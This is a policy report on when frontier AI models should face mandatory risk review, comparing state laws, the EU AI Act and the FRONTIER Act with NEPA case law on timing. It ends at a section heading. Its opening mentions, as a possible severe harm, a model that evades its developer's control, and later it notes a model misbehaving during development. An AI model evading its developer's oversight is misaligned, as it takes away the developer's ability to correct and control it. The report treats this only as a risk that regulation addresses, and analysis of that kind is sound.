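# When should a frontier AI model be reviewed? Choosing the event that triggers mandatory assessment

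## What a review trigger is and where one can be placed

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Three US states and the European Union have passed laws that require developers to assess these models for severe harms or disclose how they do so, and members of the US Congress have proposed more. These harms include help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack that no human directs, and a model that evades its developer's control. Every such law must specify a trigger, the event that makes an assessment due.

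If legislators choose public release as the trigger, a company can use a powerful model internally for months before any duty arises. Choosing the start of training avoids this delay, but there is no model yet to examine.

This report is about prospective review, an assessment of likely effects that somebody must finish before carrying out a decision. US federal agencies have done this for dams, pipelines and highways since 1970 under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). Prospective review differs from incident reporting, which comes after something has gone wrong, and from licensing, which gives an official the power to refuse, because a review only requires that someone assess the effects beforehand. Legislators can combine these tools. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, pairs a disclosure duty with a separate power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend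 a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

### The parts of a trigger

Whoever drafts a trigger must decide which event sets it off, which models it covers, who must act, and whether they must finish the review before the event or may deliver it at the same time. The main disclosure rule in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) settles all four by requiring a frontier developer to publish a report on a new or substantially modified model "before, or concurrently with," deploying it.

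The bill's trigger is deployment, which happens when a developer lets a third party use a model, change it, copy it or build it into other software. Giving the model to an outside laboratory mainly for testing does not count. Use by the company's own staff does not count either, because they are not third parties; the bill handles that separately, through periodic summaries to the Commerce Department. The bill covers models whose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, exceeded 10^26.

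The duty falls on the developer, as it usually does, but legislators can also place duties on others. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have placed obligations on auditors and on firms that supply computing power, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) by the Washington think tank CSIS. The choice matters when the developer has reasons not to disclose an event that someone else can observe.

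The word "concurrently" in the bill lets a company publish its report at the same time as its model, so an outsider who finds a flaw in the assessment will find it only after the system is in use. The developer will probably have run its tests earlier, since the bill also requires large developers to describe how they use the results in deciding whether to deploy. But because the report isn't due until release, a concurrent report is strictly disclosure, and only the testing behind it can be prospective review.

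The parts also constrain one another. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) mentions the number of users as one possible coverage threshold, the measure that decides which models or developers a trigger applies to. That measure cannot work for a trigger placed before release, because the model has no users yet. Toner and Fist (2023), summarising a series of expert workshops, list performance on benchmark tests as another option, but this cannot be used before training, when there is no model to test. A trigger at that stage can use training compute, which a developer can estimate before the run begins.

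Some duties do not depend on an event in the development or release of a particular model. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. Other duties begin when a company first exceeds a size threshold. Rules like these are tied to the developer or the calendar, and they can cover conduct that a trigger based on release would miss.

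### The life of a frontier model

Planning is the first stage. Months before a large training run, a developer designs the model, gathers and filters data, reserves chips, and trains many small models to predict how a larger one will perform. Budgets, contracts and internal memos record this work. Reviewers at this stage can examine intentions and forecasts, and the developer can still drop the project at little cost. Toner and Fist discussed a government registry covering "planned or completed" systems, under which a reporting duty could start this early.

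The main training run adjusts the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in a very large body of text, code and other data. The run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. During it, the developer saves working copies of the model, called checkpoints, and can test them.

Engineers then post-train the model by fine-tuning it on chosen examples and applying reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. This turns a text predictor into an assistant or an agent that can work alone for long stretches. Post-training produces much of a model's safe behaviour, such as refusing to help with weapons, but it can also add dangerous abilities. A developer may repeat it many times on the same underlying model.

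Internal deployment means using the model for real work inside the company that built it. Staff have it write code, run experiments, or produce training data for its successor. The company can take this step without announcing it, and outsiders may learn of it only when the company chooses to tell them.

The next step is often a limited release to selected outsiders. Anthropic released its Mythos model this way in April 2026, after the model had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems. Government testers may also get access around this time. CSIS reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before public release.

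Public release usually means access through an app or a programming interface. The weights stay on servers that the developer controls or rents, so it can watch for misuse, tighten its safeguards, or take the model down.

Some developers go further and let outsiders change the model. Fine-tuning access is a service through which customers train the model further without holding its weights. Open weights are weights that the developer has published for anyone to download and alter. The FRONTIER Act gives both as examples of changes that may call for a new report, but a developer can quickly shut down a fine-tuning service, while it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

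Developers keep updating a model for as long as it is in use. They may train it further, give it a web browser or control of a computer, or loosen a restriction that annoyed customers. Within a year, one product name can refer to several quite different systems.

These stages overlap and don't always happen in this order. A company can use a checkpoint internally while the main training run continues. Outside testers may receive a version before post-training is finished. A new model may start from an old model's weights, which makes it hard to tell an update from a new training run.

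The overlap has legal consequences. Gluck points out that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both count compute cumulatively, so later fine-tuning adds to the total from the original run. A model can finish its main run below 10^26 operations and become a frontier model some weeks later, during post-training. A review due at the start of the main run would miss such a model unless the law made the developer count its planned post-training as well. SB 53 also treats a company as a frontier developer once it starts training a model it intends to take past the threshold, although the report on that model is not due until deployment, which can be months later.

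### Early ignorance and late control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and writers on technology now call it Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change it cheaply but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, so much of the economy depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission in the early 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

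Knowledge of what a frontier model can do and control over it both change in steps. Knowledge jumps when training has produced something evaluators can test, and again when the public starts trying things no evaluator had thought of. Control falls once the developer has paid for the main training run, because it will want to earn the money back. Toner and Fist put the cost of that run at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars for the largest models of 2023. Control over the model's spread falls again, almost to nothing, when the weights become public.

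Developers and governments have more options between those two points than the dilemma suggests. A developer can redo post-training, restrict who gets access, or withdraw a model that it hosts. According to CSIS, the US government issued an export control directive on 12 June 2026 that blocked people who are not US citizens from accessing Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Such an order is useful only while the developer still holds the weights.

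Mythos is also a fair example of how late people can learn what a model can do. The Trump administration had worked against state regulation of frontier AI, and the White House briefly explored government review before release only after people had seen what Mythos could do. Compliance with the order the president eventually signed in June was voluntary.

Researchers disagree about how early to step in. Bommasani and colleagues argue that early choices in technology and policy are hard to reverse later, and their main example is the early internet. They want risk assessment to inform those choices. Toner and Fist thought it premature to write mandatory assessments into law because no agreed set of tests existed in 2023. They preferred to start with information about what a company is training, how much compute the model takes, and what the company's own tests have found. The choice of tests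 is still not fully settled. Gluck notes that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act explicitly requires any specific test.

The two positions are compatible if a law can require different things at different stages, such as a short notice before training and a full assessment once the model exists. Collingridge himself, however, put less faith in better forecasting than in keeping decisions easy to correct. By that reasoning, the strictest review should come just before steps that nobody can undo, and publishing a model's weights is the clearest example.

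### Four questions for any trigger

Collingridge's dilemma supplies two of the questions worth putting to a proposed trigger. The others concern enforcement and escape.

- What can the reviewer know at that point?
- What can the developer or the government still change?
- Who can observe that the event has happened?
- Which models, or which uses of them, never pass through it?

How much a reviewer can learn depends on access as well as the timing of the review. An evaluator can learn little about a finished model if the developer allows only two days of testing and withholds the version without safeguards. Business commitments also affect what can still be changed. A company that has already promised a model to customers can still delay it, but doing so is harder than it would have been before the promise.

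The stages differ more in who can observe them. Everyone can see a public release. A large training run is visible to the developer and probably to the data centre's operator, and Toner and Fist noted that only a small number of companies ran the necessary clusters. Internal deployment may be visible only to employees, so a law that relies on it needs some way for them to speak up. Of the state laws, SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but the RAISE Act has no such provision. Planning is the hardest stage to observe because it has no obvious start date.

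A release trigger does not cover a model that its developer keeps for internal use. It also misses stolen weights, because the thief will not file a report. If someone downloads open weights and trains the model to do something new, the original developer has released nothing further, and that person may fall below every threshold. Coverage can also be limited by geography. The RAISE Act, for example, applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

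The opposite error is to review too much. Developers abandon some models after training, and a review at the start of the training run covers those models too. Whether reviewing them is wasteful depends on the danger in question. A model that never reaches a customer can still do harm if its weights are stolen or if it misbehaves during development.

### The laws and bills

The three state laws share a template, and all of them tie their model-specific reports to deployment. California enacted the first, SB 53, in September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December, and amendments then brought it closer to the Californian text. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*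 (2026) treats the three together as a de facto national standard, although only Illinois requires yearly outside audits.

The EU AI Act is a much broader statute, with a chapter on general-purpose models. Its voluntary Code of Practice gives developers one way to comply with that chapter. CSIS finds that the EU rules cover more models and a wider set of harms than any US state law.

US Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, specifies a trigger event but imposes no duty on developers. They may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). A clause quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* expressly rules out reading the order as authority for "mandatory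 governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". TechTarget (2026) doubted that companies selling to federal agencies would feel free to decline.

Congress has not enacted a frontier AI statute. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and it would displace the core of all three state laws. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing in August for a committee markup and for new language on containing models, after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is stricter and would bar companies from deploying an advanced model without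 taking part in a federal testing programme. Both bills lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Triggering event |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Law; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model |
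| Illinois SB 315 | Law; takes effect 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 | Deployment of a new or modified frontier model |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Act in force, with duties for general-purpose models since August 2025; Code voluntary | Placing a model on the EU market; separate notice when a model reaches, or will reach, the compute threshold |
| US Executive Order 14409 | In effect since 2 June 2026; participation voluntary | Release to trusted partners |
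| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill pending in the House | Deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Bill pending in the Senate since September 2025 | Deployment of an advanced AI system |

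## How NEPA decides when a review is due

NEPA's central provision, signed into law in 1970, requires federal agencies to include a detailed statement of environmental effects in their reports on proposals for "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". The act doesn't list the projects that need a review, and agencies and courts have argued for more than fifty years about when the requirement applies. One case deals directly with how to review a technology that is still in development, in this instance a type of nuclear reactor that nobody was yet selling.

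The agency may go ahead whatever the statement finds, so the statement can help only if officials, Congress and the public read it while they can still choose an alternative. Much of the litigation has therefore been about timing.

### From a proposal to a full statement

NEPA requires only federal agencies to conduct reviews. When a mining company asks an agency for a lease or a permit, the agency must do the review before deciding whether to grant it.

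The agency must also have a proposal. Under a 2023 amendment, now in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, *The Public Health and Welfare*, a proposal exists when an agency "has a goal, is actively preparing to make a decision" about how to reach it, and can meaningfully evaluate the effects. Until the effects can be evaluated, there is no proposal and no duty to review. The wording came from regulations of the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House office that NEPA created. Congress left out a sentence from the 2020 version of CEQ's *Definitions*, which said that a proposal may exist in fact as well as by an agency's declaration.

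Next, the action must be "major". Under the 2023 definition, a major federal action is one that the agency carrying it out "determines is subject to substantial Federal control and responsibility". The U.S. Code also excludes some actions, including decisions whose effects fall entirely outside the United States, decisions in which the agency has no discretion, and private projects with little federal money or involvement.

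This definition does not measure a project's size, although the word "major" suggests it should. *Environmental Law*, a 1975 comment in the Washington University Law Quarterly, describes how courts in the 1970s disagreed about how to interpret the word. Some treated "major" as a separate test of a project's cost, planning and duration. Others weighed the size of the federal action together with its effects, as the Eighth Circuit did in a 1974 case about logging in Minnesota's Boundary Waters. Neither approach gave consistent results. Courts required a statement for the sale of 152 repossessed parcels of land in Brooklyn, but not for a mock amphibious assault by the Marines. Since 2023, size has mattered mainly at the last step, when the agency asks whether the effects are likely to be significant.

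NEPA has three levels of review. A categorical exclusion covers a class of actions, such as routine maintenance, that the agency has already found normally have no significant environmental effect, and it requires little or no new analysis. If no exclusion applies and the agency is unsure whether the effects will be significant, it writes an environmental assessment. This shorter study ends in either a "finding of no significant impact" or a decision to prepare an environmental impact statement (EIS). The EIS is the fullest level of review. It compares the proposal with alternatives, and the agency publishes a draft for public comment.

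Nobody keeps a complete count of these reviews, but in 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported CEQ's estimate that about 95 percent were categorical exclusions, under 5 percent were environmental assessments and under 1 percent were impact statements. So agencies do most of the sorting of projects after NEPA is triggered, using quick preliminary checks. The three state laws on frontier AI sort models before the trigger, using a compute threshold, and have no short assessment that could excuse a model from the full report.

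### Kleppe and the need for a proposal

In the early 1970s, growing numbers of companies were applying to mine the enormous reserves of low-sulphur coal in the Northern Great Plains, which run across Montana, Wyoming and the Dakotas. The federal government owned or controlled 60 to 80 percent of the reserves, and the Interior Department and other agencies had begun studying the whole region. *NEPA Off the Top* (1976), a commentary in the Environmental Law Reporter, describes the lawsuit that followed. The Sierra Club and other groups sued in 1973 for a single EIS on coal development across the region. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, concluded that Interior was contemplating a regional programme and sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether that programme was close enough to count as a proposal.

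The Supreme Court reversed. Interior had made local proposals and a national one but no regional one, so it owed no regional statement, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's digest of *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976). Justice Lewis Powell wrote for the majority that an agency needs its final statement at "the time at which it makes a recommendation or report on a proposal". A court that expects a proposal may not require the statement any earlier. The statement also need not cover projects that the agency is only contemplating. Officials should consider the environment while a proposal takes shape, but nobody can sue them for failing to do so until the proposal appears.

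Powell reasoned, partly on practical grounds, that without a proposal there are no definite facts to analyse, and that judges who intervene early may disrupt work that comes to nothing. *NEPA Off the Top* objects that the ruling lets an agency wait and respond to whatever private companies propose. A plan for the whole region could have put the first mines on the land easiest to restore and left fragile areas for later. Waiting also makes a successful lawsuit more disruptive, because the project may have to stop while the agency repeats work it thought was complete.

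The objection about planning is strong, and it matches Congress's concern, recorded in the Senate report on NEPA, that important decisions were being made in "small but steady increments". Still, Kleppe gives agencies and challengers a date they can identify, which any enforceable trigger needs, though the agency largely controls that date. A law requiring AI companies to assess each "planned" model would create the same temptation to leave plans vague.

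### Review before an irreversible commitment

An agency can also bind itself before it writes anything resembling a formal recommendation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, therefore requires agencies to complete their review before any "irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources".

Two cases about oil and gas leases explain what the phrase means. In the Ninth Circuit's *Conner v. Burford* (1988), the Bureau of Land Management had sold more than 700 leases on 1.35 million acres of national forest in Montana without an EIS. Some leases had a "no surface occupancy" clause, which barred the company from using the surface without further specific approval. The rest let the government put reasonable conditions on drilling but not forbid it. The ruling depended on this difference, as the same court explained a few months later in *Bob Marshall Alliance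 v. Hodel* (1988). The Bureau could sell leases with the clause before preparing an EIS, because the government could still refuse all drilling. It needed an EIS before selling leases without the clause, because the sale gave up that power.

So the test is whether the agency can still say no, and having already spent a large sum does not decide that. In *Bob Marshall*, the court also held that the agencies had to consider issuing no leases at all, even where the leases had the protective clause, because leasing could lead to later development.

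The Ninth Circuit's *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000) extended the test further. The Makah, a tribe in Washington state with a treaty right to hunt whales, wanted to resume doing so after seventy years. In March 1996 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) signed a contract promising to ask the International Whaling Commission for a quota. NOAA did not circulate a draft environmental assessment until August 1997, after a lawyer for opponents had complained. It signed a second contract that October, and four days later issued the final assessment with a finding of no significant impact.

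Two of the three judges ruled that the assessment came too late. They placed the "point of commitment" at the signing of the first contract, and thought it highly likely that the contract had slanted the assessment in favour of whaling. NOAA could have avoided the problem by making its promise conditional on the outcome of the review. Under the majority's ruling, an agency may still prefer one option, and even support a proposal, before the assessment is complete.

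Judge Andrew Kleinfeld dissented, arguing that under the logic of the lease cases the government still had the power to refuse, because whaling could not begin until the Whaling Commission had approved a quota and the agency had issued regulations. He compared such an early review to booking the hall and paying the band before the couple is engaged. He also warned that if judges look for signs of a preference, officials will keep theirs out of the written record.

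Kleinfeld's reading fits the lease cases better, but the majority was more realistic about how organisations behave. Officials who have promised a result in writing are unlikely to look hard for reasons to break the promise, even if they keep the legal right to break it. The same disagreement would arise over an AI developer that announces a launch date before finishing its safety tests.

### The breeder reactor case

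A breeder reactor makes more nuclear fuel than it uses. Fast neutrons from its core strike a blanket of uranium-238, which is common but cannot sustain a chain reaction, and turn some of it into plutonium-239, which can. After about ten years a typical breeder would have made enough plutonium to refuel itself and start a second reactor of similar size.

The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and licensed civilian nuclear power, had built experimental breeder reactors in the 1950s. By 1967 its largest civilian power project was a breeder cooled by liquid sodium. The D.C. Circuit's *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1973) describes the programme's rapid growth after that. In 1971 Nixon committed the country to a successful demonstration by 1980. Federal funding rose from $90.3 million in fiscal 1971 to $130 million in fiscal 1972, and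 the Commission expected to spend over $2 billion more. It predicted that by 2000 breeders would have as much generating capacity as all US power plants had at the time of the prediction.

The Commission agreed that each test facility and demonstration plant needed its own impact statement, but it would not prepare one for the programme as a whole, and the Scientists' Institute sued. The trial court ruled for the Commission in March 1972. Under that ruling, reported in the Environmental Law Reporter's *Scientists' Institute for Public Information v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1972), a statement would be due only when a demonstration plant was built.

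On appeal, the Commission's lawyers made two arguments that were somewhat in tension. They argued that NEPA applied to particular facilities, not to research programmes. They also argued that if it did apply to this programme, it was too early for a review, because any forecast would mean looking into a "crystal ball".

Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for the D.C. Circuit, rejected both. He reasoned that an agency that develops a reactor affects the environment in the same way as one that grants a permit, by allowing somebody else to act, since no utility can build the reactor until the technology exists. Wright added that heavy investment in a technology creates pressure to use it, so by the time the reactor is ready to sell, the money already spent has biased the decision toward using it. *Application of NEPA to Long-Range Technology Development Programs* (1973) called the ruling a landmark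 because earlier litigation had largely concerned individual projects.

Wright described much the same dilemma about timing as Collingridge did seven years later. The trial judge had said that nobody needs a statement at the stage of E=mc², that everybody agrees one is due long before a thousand breeder plants are running, and that the difficulty is finding the point in between. Wright wrote that a statement during early research would be guesswork in the manner of Jules Verne or H. G. Wells. Once the technology has proved itself commercially, the statement will be accurate but nearly useless, because the decisions have already been made. He proposed weighing four factors and found that a statement was due straight away on all four.

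| Factor | Evidence in the breeder case |
|---|---|
| How likely is commercial use, and how soon? | A presidential commitment to a demonstration by 1980, and a detailed schedule dating from 1968 |
| How much meaningful information exists about the effects, and about the alternatives? | Existing estimates of waste per plant, land needed for storage, and reactor numbers through 2000; studies comparing other energy sources |
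| How far is the programme making irretrievable commitments and closing off options? | Over $100 million of federal money a year, which by the Commission's own admission slowed work on rival technologies |
| How severe will the effects be if the technology succeeds? | An expected 600,000 cubic feet of high-level radioactive waste by 2000, dangerous for hundreds of years |

Wright's best argument was that the Commission was already making long-range forecasts. It had published a cost-benefit analysis with projections beyond 2000 and used it to persuade Congress to fund the programme, but had not tried to quantify environmental costs. Wright reasoned that if the Commission trusted its forecasts enough to ask for money, it could make similar forecasts about waste. An AI company that predicts a model's abilities for its investors would likewise struggle to convince a reviewer that prediction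 is impossible.

The court declared only that a statement was due, because the Scientists' Institute had not asked for an order to stop work. It left the first judgement about timing to agencies, but told those with long research programmes to check regularly, perhaps every year, whether the time for a statement had come. An agency that decided to wait should give its reasons in writing. A legislature could copy this yearly check even if it found the four factors too loose to serve as a trigger.

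The breeder forecasts were badly wrong. Congress stopped funding the planned demonstration plant at Clinch River, Tennessee, in 1983, and no commercial breeder was running in the United States in 2000. The court had treated the developer's confidence as evidence that the technology was coming, but developers are often too confident. As a result, the government had to review the effects of a commercial breeder industry that never developed. Requiring certainty before a review could make the review come too late, which is a much harder mistake to correct.

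### How much of the breeder ruling survives

Three years later, in *Kleppe*, the Supreme Court disapproved of the D.C. Circuit's attempt to apply the same four factors to coal. In 1979 the Court also removed one of the two grounds for the breeder decision. Wright had reasoned that the Commission's yearly budget request was a "proposal for legislation", but *Andrus v. Sierra Club* held that requests for appropriations need no impact statement.

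The other ground, that the programme was itself a major federal action, is stronger. *Comprehensive Planning Under NEPA* (1975) had pointed out before *Kleppe* that the breeder case involved a single federal programme which the government admitted it was running. In the coal case, the government denied having one. *NEPA Off the Top* relied on this difference to doubt that the Supreme Court would have reversed the breeder ruling. The 2023 definition of a proposal also supports this ground, because the Atomic Energy Commission had a goal, decided each year how to reach it, and had already estimated many of the effects.

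On this reading, the four factors can help decide when a programme that clearly exists is ready for a statement, but they cannot make a set of studies count as a proposal. An agency might therefore avoid preparing a statement by running its research as a loose collection of experiments and never adopting a plan, which Congress is unlikely to have intended.

### Delay and the changes since 2023

Critics of NEPA complain mainly about time. CEQ predicted in 1981 that agencies could finish most impact statements within twelve months. According to later CEQ figures cited in *Using AI in NEPA Review* (Saren, 2025), statements took an average of 4.5 years across the government, and a quarter took more than six years. Those for federal highway projects averaged more than seven years. These figures exclude delays from lawsuits over the review. Fear of such lawsuits also makes the documents longer,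 and some run to thousands of pages. Schiff and Yates, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, blame much of this on lower courts, which they say transformed the act in the decades after Congress passed it.

Defenders can reply that these averages cover only reviews that reach an EIS, which are under 1 percent of the total. The 4.5 years also includes time when a sponsor is looking for money or redesigning the project. And the breeder case is a fair example of what the law is for, because an agency had counted the benefits of its favourite technology decades ahead and left out the environmental costs. But the critics are right that delay matters, and it would matter more for frontier AI because a 4.5-year review would outlast several generations of models.

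In 2023, Congress set deadlines of one year for an environmental assessment and two years for an environmental impact statement (EIS), though agencies can extend them. It also set page limits, normally 75 for an assessment and 150 for an EIS. The two-year limit began as a goal in a 2017 executive order from President Trump, which President Biden revoked in 2021 before signing a similar limit into law in 2023.

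The Supreme Court then decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* in May 2025. The Surface Transportation Board had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah's Uinta Basin, and the D.C. Circuit faulted it for not analysing the oil drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The justices reversed that ruling 8 to 0, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). They held that courts owe agencies "substantial deference" and that the Board did not have to consider projects separate in time and place from the railway. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision* quotes the Court's description of NEPA as a "procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock".

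Lawyers disagree about how new this is. Perkins Coie thinks it reinforces *Kleppe*, which had already deferred to agencies on the scope of a review. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the Court clarified the old standards, modified them or announced new ones. In *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County*, Marotta expects that in practice more projects will go ahead even where a court finds a mistake in the review.

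*Seven County* may threaten the breeder ruling more than *Kleppe* does. Wright had examined the Commission's records closely and found no rational basis for waiting, and a judge today would have to defer more to the agency. The environmental damage would also have come from plants that utilities built years later, and an agency could now describe those as separate projects. But the whole purpose of the programme was to get those plants built, and the Commission would have licensed them itself, whereas the railway board had no such control over oil wells.

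CEQ's regulations have also been rescinded. Agencies had treated them as binding since 1978, but in 2024 the D.C. Circuit held in *Marin Audubon Society v. FAA* that CEQ had no authority to issue binding rules, as Venable's *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026) explains. On his first day back in office, Trump ordered CEQ to propose rescinding the regulations, according to the council's *CEQ NEPA Rulemaking*. CEQ withdrew them through an interim rule in February 2025, and its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the withdrawal final on 8 January 2026. CEQ's chairman, Katherine Scarlett, said the change would restore common sense to permitting, according to Eos' *Plan to End NEPA's "Regulatory Reign of Terror" Is Finalized*. CEQ had received more than 108,000 comments, including strong opposition from a coalition of environmental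 groups.

Each agency now works mainly from its own procedures, as the law firm Pillsbury notes, and Congress has shown renewed interest in amending the act. Many agencies' procedures were decades old and inconsistent with the 2023 amendments when CEQ withdrew its rules, according to Harvard Law School's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*.

The withdrawal also weakens the irreversible commitment test. In *Metcalf* the Ninth Circuit derived the test from the since-withdrawn CEQ regulations, which required agencies to start their review "at the earliest possible time". Judges may keep the test as precedent, or because the statute still requires an EIS to describe any irreversible commitment of resources, but that requirement covers what an EIS contains, not when it is due. Anyone who borrows the test for an AI law should write it into the statute so that a later administration cannot repeal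 it by rule.

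## Finding a government action behind a private model

NEPA covers a private project only if there is a government action nexus, which is a permit, grant, contract or other official act that connects the project to a federal agency. If a company trains a frontier model with its own money and chips, in a data centre it built on private land, no federal official has to approve the training run, so NEPA does not require a review, however dangerous the model may be. AI companies have many dealings with the government, but few of these would bring a training run under NEPA, and a developer could avoid most of them.

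### The 2023 exclusions

Such a run would fall under two of the exclusions Congress listed in 2023. The U.S. Code excludes non-federal actions with "no or minimal Federal funding", and those with little federal involvement if an agency "cannot control the outcome of the project".

The list also excludes loans and loan guarantees, unless the agency has enough control over how the borrower uses the money. It excludes enforcement actions entirely, so the Justice Department could sue a developer over an unsafe model without preparing an impact statement.

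A mine or pipeline that private investors pay for can still fall under NEPA despite the funding exclusion, because granting a permit is itself a federal action. The Congressional Research Service lists permits and licences among the actions that NEPA covers. Lawyers still argue about how much of the private project the agency must examine before it decides whether to grant the permit.

### A permit for one part of a project

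The "small federal handle" problem is whether a federal permit for one part of a private project makes the whole project a federal action. *The Limits of Federal Environmental Responsibility and Control* (Ellis and Smith, 1988) describes two early examples, both from 1980. In one, a power company needed a federal permit for the river crossing on its 67-mile line, and the Eighth Circuit held that the permit did not make the whole line a federal action. In the other, the Fifth Circuit reached the same result for a plant that needed a permit for its outfall pipe.

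A 1978 case about a Delaware hospital was harder. The owner planned an $88 million building programme and wanted federal approval of the cost so that it could recover the money through Medicare and Medicaid. It received more than a third of its revenue from such federal programmes and admitted that it would not build without the approval. The Third Circuit still found no federal action, because the law did not forbid the owner to build without approval.

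The D.C. Circuit made the same distinction between practical and legal need in 1987. The Environmental Protection Agency had barred companies from building certain plants until it finished the NEPA review for their pollution permits. The agency argued that no rational company would build a plant before getting the permit to run it. The court saw the practical force of this argument but struck down the ban because the permit governed discharges, not construction.

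The Ninth Circuit had given practical need more weight. In two 1970s cases, the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal electricity supplier, had agreed to supply private metal plants and build power lines to them. The court held that these contracts made the plants part of a federal action. Ellis and Smith, who had argued the NEPA issues in the 1987 case, thought this was wrong because it let the government hold up construction it had no legal power to control. Later courts have mostly taken the narrower view, though a data centre that could not run without Bonneville's electricity would be a good test of that view.

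The most useful comparison for AI is the D.C. Circuit's *Sierra Club v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (2015). It concerned the Flanagan South oil pipeline, which crossed nearly 2,000 bodies of water or wetlands, according to E&E News' *Judges rule NEPA study not needed for oil sands project*. The Sierra Club argued that federal approvals and easements had given the go-ahead to the whole pipeline. The court held that agencies did not have to review the parts outside federal control. Judge Janice Rogers Brown wrote separately that three facts settled the case: a private company was building mostly on private land, federal agencies controlled only a small part of the route, and no statute authorised the government to oversee the construction of domestic oil pipelines. A private training run has close equivalents to all three.

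The narrow view has a drawback, which Legal Planet's *NEPA in the Supreme Court on the Eve of Oral Argument* (2024) points out: a pipeline may be unable to go ahead without its water permit, so the permit is a cause of the whole project. But an agency that studies the whole pipeline must either act on what it learns, which may stretch a law about waterways beyond what Congress intended, or ignore it, which makes the study pointless. This problem would be worse for AI, because an Army engineer who decides whether a company may fill a wetland is poorly placed to judge whether a model could help somebody build a weapon.

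### The Large Hadron Collider

Two private plaintiffs who feared human extinction have asked a court to apply NEPA. In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre particle accelerator on the French-Swiss border. They alleged that its collisions could destroy the Earth by turning it into a "strangelet" (a lump of exotic matter), making a small black hole, or setting off a runaway reaction through a magnetic monopole (a hypothetical particle with only one magnetic pole). They argued that the US agencies helping to pay for the collider had to comply with NEPA before it ran.

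CERN, the European organisation that built the collider, is not a US agency, so whether there was a US government action depended on the American contribution. *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, 2008) looked at the federal share of the funding and of the control.

The Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation had contributed $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, or about 9 percent. Courts in earlier cases had found no major federal action where the federal share was 10, 6 and 1.6 percent. The agencies also planned to help pay for running the machine, but Judge Helen Gillmor refused to count money they had only budgeted.

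Their control was even smaller. The United States had agreed to help build 38 of roughly 1,890 superconducting magnets and two of the four detectors. It could send a nonvoting observer to CERN's council. Gillmor concluded that there was no major federal action and dismissed the case without deciding whether the collider was safe.

The Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) upheld the dismissal for a different reason. The judges held that Wagner had no standing to sue because he had alleged only a speculative fear. They added that a ruling in his favour would not have bound CERN, which could have carried on.

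The size of the alleged catastrophe did not affect whether the project was federal. In the breeder reactor case, Judge Wright had treated the severity of the effects as a reason for early review, but the government ran that programme. Someone who sued over a private AI model would face the same obstacle as Sancho and Wagner, even with much better evidence of danger. Standing would also be a problem, since a court could easily call an unprecedented catastrophe speculative.

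### The frost experiment

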